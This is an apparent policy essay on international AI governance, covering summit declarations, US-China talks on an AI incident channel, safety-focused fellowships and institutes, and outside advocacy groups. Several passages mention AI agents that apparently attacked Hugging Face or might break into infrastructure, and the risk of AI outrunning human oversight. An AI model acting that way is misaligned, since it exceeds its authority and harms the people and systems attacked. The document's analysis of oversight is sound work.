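The United States and the United Kingdom again endorsed the summit declaration at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, which is entirely voluntary and concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it created nothing with the power to govern.

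| Summit | Who backed the text | Who did not | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power refused | Identify shared risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | The United States and Britain | Widen access to AI and make it sustainable |
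| New Delhi, 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power refused | Spread the benefits of AI |

The number of supporters roughly tripled while the texts included less and less about catastrophe. That resembles Barrett's trade-off between broad and deep agreements, although the changes of host and American president probably mattered as much. The thresholds are the clearest loss. More than two years after Seoul, the Call for Control still did not specify them.

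### The American–Chinese talks

Talks between two governments have to satisfy only those two, rather than 90. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and there was no second round under Biden.

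The two presidents did reach a narrower agreement in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had already discussed the idea unofficially. The promise required little change from either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, and nobody can verify that they are keeping it. But it covered one specific decision, and both governments included it in their official summaries of the meeting.

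The talks resumed under Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders had also agreed on "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) points out that the two governments define the term differently. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

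Xi then came to Washington and met Trump for about 90 minutes on 24 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on a channel for AI incidents in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

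Trump gave conflicting accounts of what China wanted. Hours before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He later told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, Al Bayan reported.

Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as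 China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

### American and Chinese wording

On the dialogue and the channel, the two governments differ mainly over what to call the technology. They diverge more on human control.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| The talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, on risks and benefits | China-US AI Dialogue, on risks and benefits |
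| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Human control, September | No mention in the fact sheet's passage on the dialogue and channel | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Human control, November | Bessent, on television: humans must take part in military decisions | Xi: prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Al Bayan reported a more careful statement from a Chinese spokesperson, who said that China respected the wording the American side had adopted. The wording seems harmless while everyone understands that Trump means AI in general, but it would matter in a binding agreement. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so a channel for "SI incidents" would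 not cover any existing system.

The understanding on military AI is much less certain. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a limit on "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's published words, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), concern human control of AI in general and do not mention the armed forces.

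Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If a general approved an attack and then let drones choose their own targets, a human would have launched the major operation, but machines would have made many of the military decisions in it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers far less, but both governments published it.

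### What an incident channel needs

People have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was in fact a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum and technical annex that set out the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The line opened ten weeks later, and operators tested it every hour.

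The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. The Soviets might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel would have a similar purpose. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, but a government may not know what a company's agents are doing. OpenAI says it took about a week to work out that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

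Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network. The US government can explain the break-in to the Chinese government only if the developer notices and reports it, US officials recognise it as an incident and know whom to contact, and someone on the Chinese side answers. The table shows how much of this process the governments have made public.

| What the channel needs | What is public | The 1963 hotline |
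|---|---|---|
| A definition of "incident" | Nothing | No definition beyond use in an emergency |
| A threshold for reporting | Nothing | None; the leaders decided |
| Named staff at each end | Nothing | Terminals with operators at fixed locations |
| Reporting by companies at home | Some general or local rules, none tied to the channel | Not needed for the governments' own forces |
| A duty to answer | Nothing | Prompt delivery to the leader, but no duty to reply |

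The fact sheet gave no start date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Neither government appears to have published the channel's terms since, though they may have agreed on some of these points privately.

It will be awkward to define which incidents a channel should cover. An investor consulted by AFP asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, VOA reported. A channel could handle accidents fairly easily, since the country responsible would usually want to explain what happened, but a government that had launched an attack would probably deny it over the channel too.

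Experts also disagree about the threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, officials would send more messages, which would give them practice but expose more of the companies' failures to a rival. Under Chan's, they might first use the channel for real in the middle of a crisis.

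Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons would have to reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would also need a way to contact them.

Before any of that, both governments would need laws that make major AI companies report serious incidents. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though those rules were not written for autonomous agents. California requires large developers to report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Neither rule requires anyone to inform the other country.

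No agreement can guarantee that a government will answer the phone in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Later that year, Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would answer in a crisis. It accepted that calls could reduce the risk of accidental escalation, but argued that they could do little about deliberate escalation.

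Even if a call is answered, one government may not believe the other's claim that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Logs from the developer's computers could support an honest explanation, but they might reveal how its models work or where its defences are weak. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

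### Why neither government offers to slow down

Trump mainly argues that the United States is ahead in AI and should stay there. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it, according to Stan. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but granted that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also argues that rules would destroy AI's potential. Bessent added that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

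China sounds friendlier to global rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. But it has not offered to slow AI development either. The 2023 initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and after the May summit the foreign ministry spoke of both promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese readout that Stan quoted.

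Beijing could hold these views sincerely and still benefit from them. Shared rules would restrain the country ahead in AI more than one trying to catch up, and a partner that stopped guarding against China would presumably sell it better chips. If Beijing accepted inspectors, that would be much stronger evidence of good faith than an official readout of a meeting.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The best AI chip that China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200. Bessent called it second-tier and said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them.

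A day before the new restrictions, the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

In an assurance game, the restrictions probably make Beijing less confident that Washington would hold back. Washington can reply that the same restrictions protect the lead that makes talks politically possible. Chan told AFP that Trump has more leeway to approve discussions about AI because he is confident in the American lead. But that confidence also gives him less reason to accept limits, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

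### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of the talks hope that officials who exchange minor information now will trust each other with more later. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks it would be easiest to start by discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Sisson expects no breakthrough but told VOA that a modest agreement could be a basis for further cooperation. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty also starts with modest measures, including secure lines between officials.

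The hotline seems to support them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the 1963 hotline memorandum. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The 1971 agreement included a rough definition of an incident and a duty to report one, both of which the memorandum lacked.

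The agreements that followed are hard to credit to the hotline, though. Negotiations on nuclear tests had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis probably helped to produce both the hotline and the test ban in 1963. The duty to notify took another eight years, which is too long for governments that expect AI to change greatly within two or three.

Small steps are also easy to reverse. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, a separate issue. The current trade truce needs renewing by 10 January 2027. A new Congress takes office that month, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may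 already be close to the most the relationship allows, although he sees some value in the talks for building confidence.

The AI summits are another warning, since the process continued from one summit to the next while the promised thresholds disappeared. A channel between governments would be worth having even if it only prevented one misunderstanding, so its supporters do not need to claim that it will lead to anything more.

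Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The United States has narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy and technological innovation, which includes AI (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). That makes a G20 agreement on limits on AI unlikely. Washington and Beijing could still use the meeting to decide who will answer the incident channel, since they do not need the other members' consent.

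## Placing safety-minded people in public roles

If a real warning ever comes through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, someone in each government will have to understand what an AI agent has done and explain it to a minister. Few people in government can do that, partly because AI companies pay far more than ministries. Some people who fear a catastrophe therefore try to take public roles themselves or raise money so that others can.

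A placement affects international coordination only if every link in a long chain holds:

1. An organisation recruits people who know the technology and teaches them how government works.
2. A public office takes them on, as fellows for a fixed term or as employees.
3. They see drafts and attend meetings early enough to comment.
4. A law, budget or decision changes because of their work.
5. The change alters what their government seeks from other governments.

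Suppose an engineer joins the staff of a Senate committee, sees a draft bill on AI and suggests requiring developers to report serious incidents within a day. If Congress passes the bill with that clause, American diplomats can offer China prompt reports and ask for the same in return. If any step fails, the engineer's suggestion won't lead to an exchange of reports with China.

Fellowship organisations publish good figures for the first two links, because they can count people. Job descriptions give some idea of the third. The fourth rarely leaves a public record, because aides write in the senator's name. There is hardly any evidence on the fifth, and the best of it comes from Britain.

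### Preparing for decisions nobody can foresee

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the main argument for building up people and expertise. He predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on circumstances nobody can know yet, such as how strong governments are and what kind of danger they face. He still thought planning was worthwhile, because planners learn things they can adapt when the time comes. But they can use that knowledge only if people in power trust them enough to have them "in the room".

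In Dafoe's model, AI governance research produces assets that later help somebody make a good decision. These assets include written answers to questions, as well as competent advisers, their connections and their authority. Dafoe guessed that the last three account for about 80 per cent of the research's value.

Dafoe's example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that neither could have predicted, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost blocked it. In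 Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, then distorted the plan and argued for it poorly.

The story shows that individuals matter, but Groves and Baruch had influence too. Dafoe notes that Groves's control of the information let him convince American leaders that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. An expert with trusted access can mislead a government as well as inform it. The Soviet Union also refused the resulting plan, and better staff work in Washington might not have changed that.

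Dafoe accepts that written solutions become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer. Several groups have drafted AI treaties since 2020, so written proposals have probably become somewhat more valuable relative to people in public roles. But a negotiator given one of those drafts would still need someone to explain which thresholds could be changed.

### Two fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, runs the programme that comes closest to Dafoe's idea. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon funds a full-time placement for a year or two.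 Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists with members and committees of Congress. It is a useful comparison because it covers topics from data privacy to energy and does not select applicants for concern about catastrophe.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's placement figures come from one of its own job advertisements. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, covers what the early fellows did next. The TechCongress figures come from its own *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and *Where They're Serving*.

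| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | More than 80 from 2022 to early 2026 | 130 by the end of 2025 |
| 2026 cohort | 35, its largest | 15 |
| Hosts | Congress, federal agencies, the White House, think tanks | Congress |
| What fellows did next | All early finishers stayed in policy or public service | 30 became full-time congressional staff, and 5 more did so in 2025 |

About 27 per cent of TechCongress fellows have taken permanent jobs in Congress. Horizon's figure is 100 per cent, but it comes from a smaller group and includes people who went to think tanks. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge how the fellowship affects careers, and much of its evidence came from fellows, who had reason to praise the programme. Horizon has kept growing, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places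 in a 2027 cohort.

The fellows' work is more informative about the third link. Nine of the 15 TechCongress fellows of 2026 have AI in their job descriptions, including one who covers AI and chips for the House committee on competition with China. A tenth works on export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. None of the descriptions mentions an international agreement.

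The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one Horizon fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence law, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

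The most visible work by these fellows on foreign policy concerns keeping chips from China. That may reduce risk by slowing a rival that would take fewer precautions, but it probably also makes Beijing less willing to trust American restraint. People who fear advanced AI can still push their government away from an agreement, so whether a placement helps coordination depends on what the person does there.

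### Who pays the fellows?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading an inquiry into AI rules. According to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), each of his three main allies on AI legislation had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

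One of the critics' charges was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Lazzaro described it as tied to Anthropic as well. Both companies would benefit from a licensing system that small rivals cannot afford. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest.

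Critics also suspected an undeclared agenda. Open Philanthropy is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists rank AI catastrophe among the most important problems. Politico's sources feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules on present harms that would bind companies now. Voters can look up a senator's donors, but they could not easily find out that a foundation with strong views on AI was paying the aide who drafted the senator's bill.

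Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are among those companies' sharper critics. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. The work on export controls is also evidence against a simple account of industry capture, because the controls reduce chipmakers' sales to China.

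Horizon's defence is weaker on funding. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, a foundation run by the couple behind Open Philanthropy, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Another 47 per cent came through two organisations that mainly pass on other people's donations, so the original donors can remain anonymous. Horizon may well have many donors, as it says, but outsiders cannot check how independent they are of one another.

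The defence also weakens the case for placements as a way to reduce risk. If Horizon does not influence what its fellows think or do, a donor worried about catastrophe is paying for general technical knowledge in government. That might still be worth the money. A donor who expects more must be relying on self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship on it. Horizon can truthfully say that it does not screen for ideology and still produce a group whose views differ from those of the average congressional aide.

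Technology companies also fund placements. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the funders of AI fellows placed in Congress by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Five large technology companies also spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, several times Horizon's yearly income. But lobbyists must register and name their clients, which supports requiring fellows to disclose as much. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are no long-term substitute for experts employed by the government.

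### Britain's taskforce

Britain hired experts directly. Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth to chair it in June. Hogarth was a technology investor who had publicly called that spring for companies to slow down. By his account, the responsible department then had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and his advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the American researcher Paul Christiano. The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November.

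Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, gives Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates much of the credit for the government's interest in AI safety (*AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*). If he is right, persuasion from outside came before the hiring, so the placements did not cause that interest, though they gave it a budget and a staff that could outlast Sunak.

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and its work on loss of control continued after its name changed to "security" in 2025. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued for international action in late 2026, he cited the institute's judgement that AI could outrun human oversight. He was using the work of staff hired by an earlier government to support a proposal to other countries, which is the fifth link in the chain. He might have made the same proposal without them, since the attack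 on Hugging Face had alarmed many leaders who had no such institute, but he would have had to rely more on companies to tell him how serious the danger was.

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the now standard method of training models on human ratings, and had founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. His new job was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

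In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. Others pointed out that he had put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 per cent, and asked whether somebody with that view could run neutral tests. His supporters could reply that few people had thought as hard about how to test for such dangers. Publishing a test also lets others check the result, whatever the tester believes. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release.

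The institute's position changed with the presidency. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's term for AI.

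The centre still runs voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In March 2026 its chief of staff said that one of its main tasks was to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026). A safety researcher who takes a job there may improve the tests, but the centre's mandate abroad is to resist other countries' rules.

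CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, an AI safety researcher, got the job in April 2026 and lost it within a week. The White House removed him after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Like Christiano's critics, the people who removed Burns objected to his associations, and he had had little time to do anything in the job that they could object to.

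Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the head of NIST was still filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research. In June a Republican senator had asked it to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and in August other members of Congress asked for an explanation. Its web page still features an assessment of a Chinese model released in June. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White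 House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

Both could be right. Dafoe wanted experts to have trusted access to power, and an office that reports to the White House has more of that access than one that publishes papers. But reporting to the White House would also give other governments less reason to believe the centre. If an American model caused an incident in China, Chinese officials would give little weight to a technical report that the White House could have edited.

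NIST (2026) plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, although the stated purposes include American dominance over foreign competitors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give the centre a permanent basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, also told Congress that the centre could use more money.

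For now, the bigger decisions seem to be made elsewhere. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to him on AI risks, and will reportedly consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and the other members named in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* are officials, politicians and an investor, with no AI safety researcher among them.

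### When the patron leaves

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen came close to measuring how much an insider's influence depends on one powerful person. They studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator, and found that the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists still had their knowledge of policy and procedure, which suggests that clients had also been paying for their connection to the senator.

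Revenue is only a rough measure of a lobbyist's influence, and fellows, unlike lobbyists, do not sell their contacts. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so most of it did not depend on one patron. Still, a programme that placed all its fellows with one party, or in offices that one president controls, would take a considerable risk. Horizon has some protection because it places fellows with both parties. The American institute depended on executive decisions that the next president could reverse, which is why Obernolte's attempt to write it into law matters.

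Leicht thinks the problem goes beyond any one patron. He argues that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and could quickly find out which side an expert had taken in earlier fights. Republicans associated AI safety with Joe Biden and retaliated against it, while Democrats had not adopted it as a cause and did not protect it. He warned that renaming safety as security would not help unless the policies also changed. The events of 2026 have made politicians worry more, but Burns's removal suggests that they still check an expert's past.

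Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, is more hopeful because she expects political interest to rise and fall. She recommends strengthening governments' ability to monitor AI, which also serves national security and innovation, and preparing proposals for when interest returns. Staff in permanent posts can do both while interest is low, provided the government keeps them. Britain did, and its institute was ready when interest returned in 2026.

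### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU's AI Act, and planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. The Commission pays their salaries, so the dispute over private funders hardly arises. Technical staff there may also have more direct influence than a fellow in Washington, because the Commission was due to gain the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026. However, there seems to be no public evidence that hiring safety-minded people has changed any of the office's decisions. Its rules also generally limit recruitment to EU citizens, although many of the people with the most relevant experience are American or British.

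Nothing like Horizon could operate in China. The Communist Party controls senior appointments, and a law in force since 2017 puts foreign non-profit organisations under police supervision. The nearest equivalent is a seat on an official expert committee. In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That June it published eight principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Xi Jinping used similar language about human control in 2026. It is very hard to tell from outside China whether the committee influenced him or the ministry chose scholars who already agreed with the leadership.

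## Advising officials from outside government

Experts who cannot or do not want to work for a government can still advise the people who do. Some privately help civil servants write documents that are already part of their job. Others brief legislators and ask them to take a public position, hoping that ministers will eventually have to respond. Experts from rival countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogue, then tell their own governments what the other side might accept.

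These forms of advice depend on very different numbers of people. A private adviser may need only one official to copy a paragraph into a draft. A campaigner in parliament needs a majority, or at least a worried minister, and a Track II participant needs two governments to agree.

### Private help for civil servants

A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that about 70 per cent of its work is private, mainly memos and letters each written for a single policymaker. The co-founder started out in public campaigning and at first found this kind of work alien and slightly distasteful.

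The co-founder describes three kinds of meeting. In the "bazooka", a visitor delivers an urgent message about catastrophe, whatever the official happens to be working on. In the "useful assistant" meeting, the visitor asks what the official needs this month and supplies it, perhaps a short note on a subject that has little to do with catastrophe, or an introduction to the right person. The third kind may follow weeks or months later, when the official calls with a question closer to the visitor's real concern. By then the visitor is a trusted adviser and an insider, though not a government employee, and can expect the official to listen seriously.

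The argument against the bazooka is that a campaigner can annoy some of a parliament's hundreds of members and still work with the others, but in a French ministry perhaps three or four people matter for AI policy, and they all know each other. CeSIA therefore concentrates on the executive, which makes most French decisions about AI that the European Union has not already made.

Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began and the OECD runs, companies publish answers to a common list of questions about how they manage risk. CeSIA says it helped to add questions about whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable. Companies in several countries now face the same questions without a treaty. But answering is voluntary, and governments found after the Seoul summit that agreeing on a common risk threshold is much harder than asking companies for theirs.

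How much else private advice achieves is hard to tell. CeSIA's co-founder listed several major policy decisions as products of invisible work, but a critic from the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had contributed much to them. The co-founder agreed that CeSIA had been absent from most of the relevant meetings and claimed only a few contributions that outsiders can check now or soon. These include the Hiroshima questions and part of a UNESCO draft on "red lines", things that AI should never do. Officials rarely say when they have borrowed from a memo, so if five groups send similar memos, each can sincerely believe that its own made the difference.

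The critic's other, more serious objection is that hardly anyone sees a foolish memo, so other experts can't attack it as they could a foolish open letter. If the memo persuades a ministry that AI safety groups waste its time, other groups may lose their access without learning why. Advisers who depend on being welcome also have a reason to avoid raising worries that would spoil the meeting. An official could talk to them for a year and conclude that none of them was especially worried. The co-founder agrees that this is a danger and thinks advisers must say what they believe at some point, but there is no obvious rule for when.

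### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 compute-cap treaty proposal, advises officials publicly. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks campaigners first to design policies against superintelligence and the abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research. They then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI is using this bottom-up method to pursue a top-down agreement. It wants countries to pass these policies at home and then build enough pressure for a treaty.

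The British campaign began in late 2024. By mid-2026 ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and that over 100 legislators supported its campaign. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* puts the number of parliamentarians briefed at more than 200, which presumably includes other countries.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author give the most detailed count of the campaign's signatories. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of politicians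 probably signed by email or before their meeting. Politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation.

To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. The table shows three of them.

| Campaign | Who signed | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | Two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a bill |
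| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5½ years | Support for its own bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum in 2016, for which many others also pushed |
| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 3½ years | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

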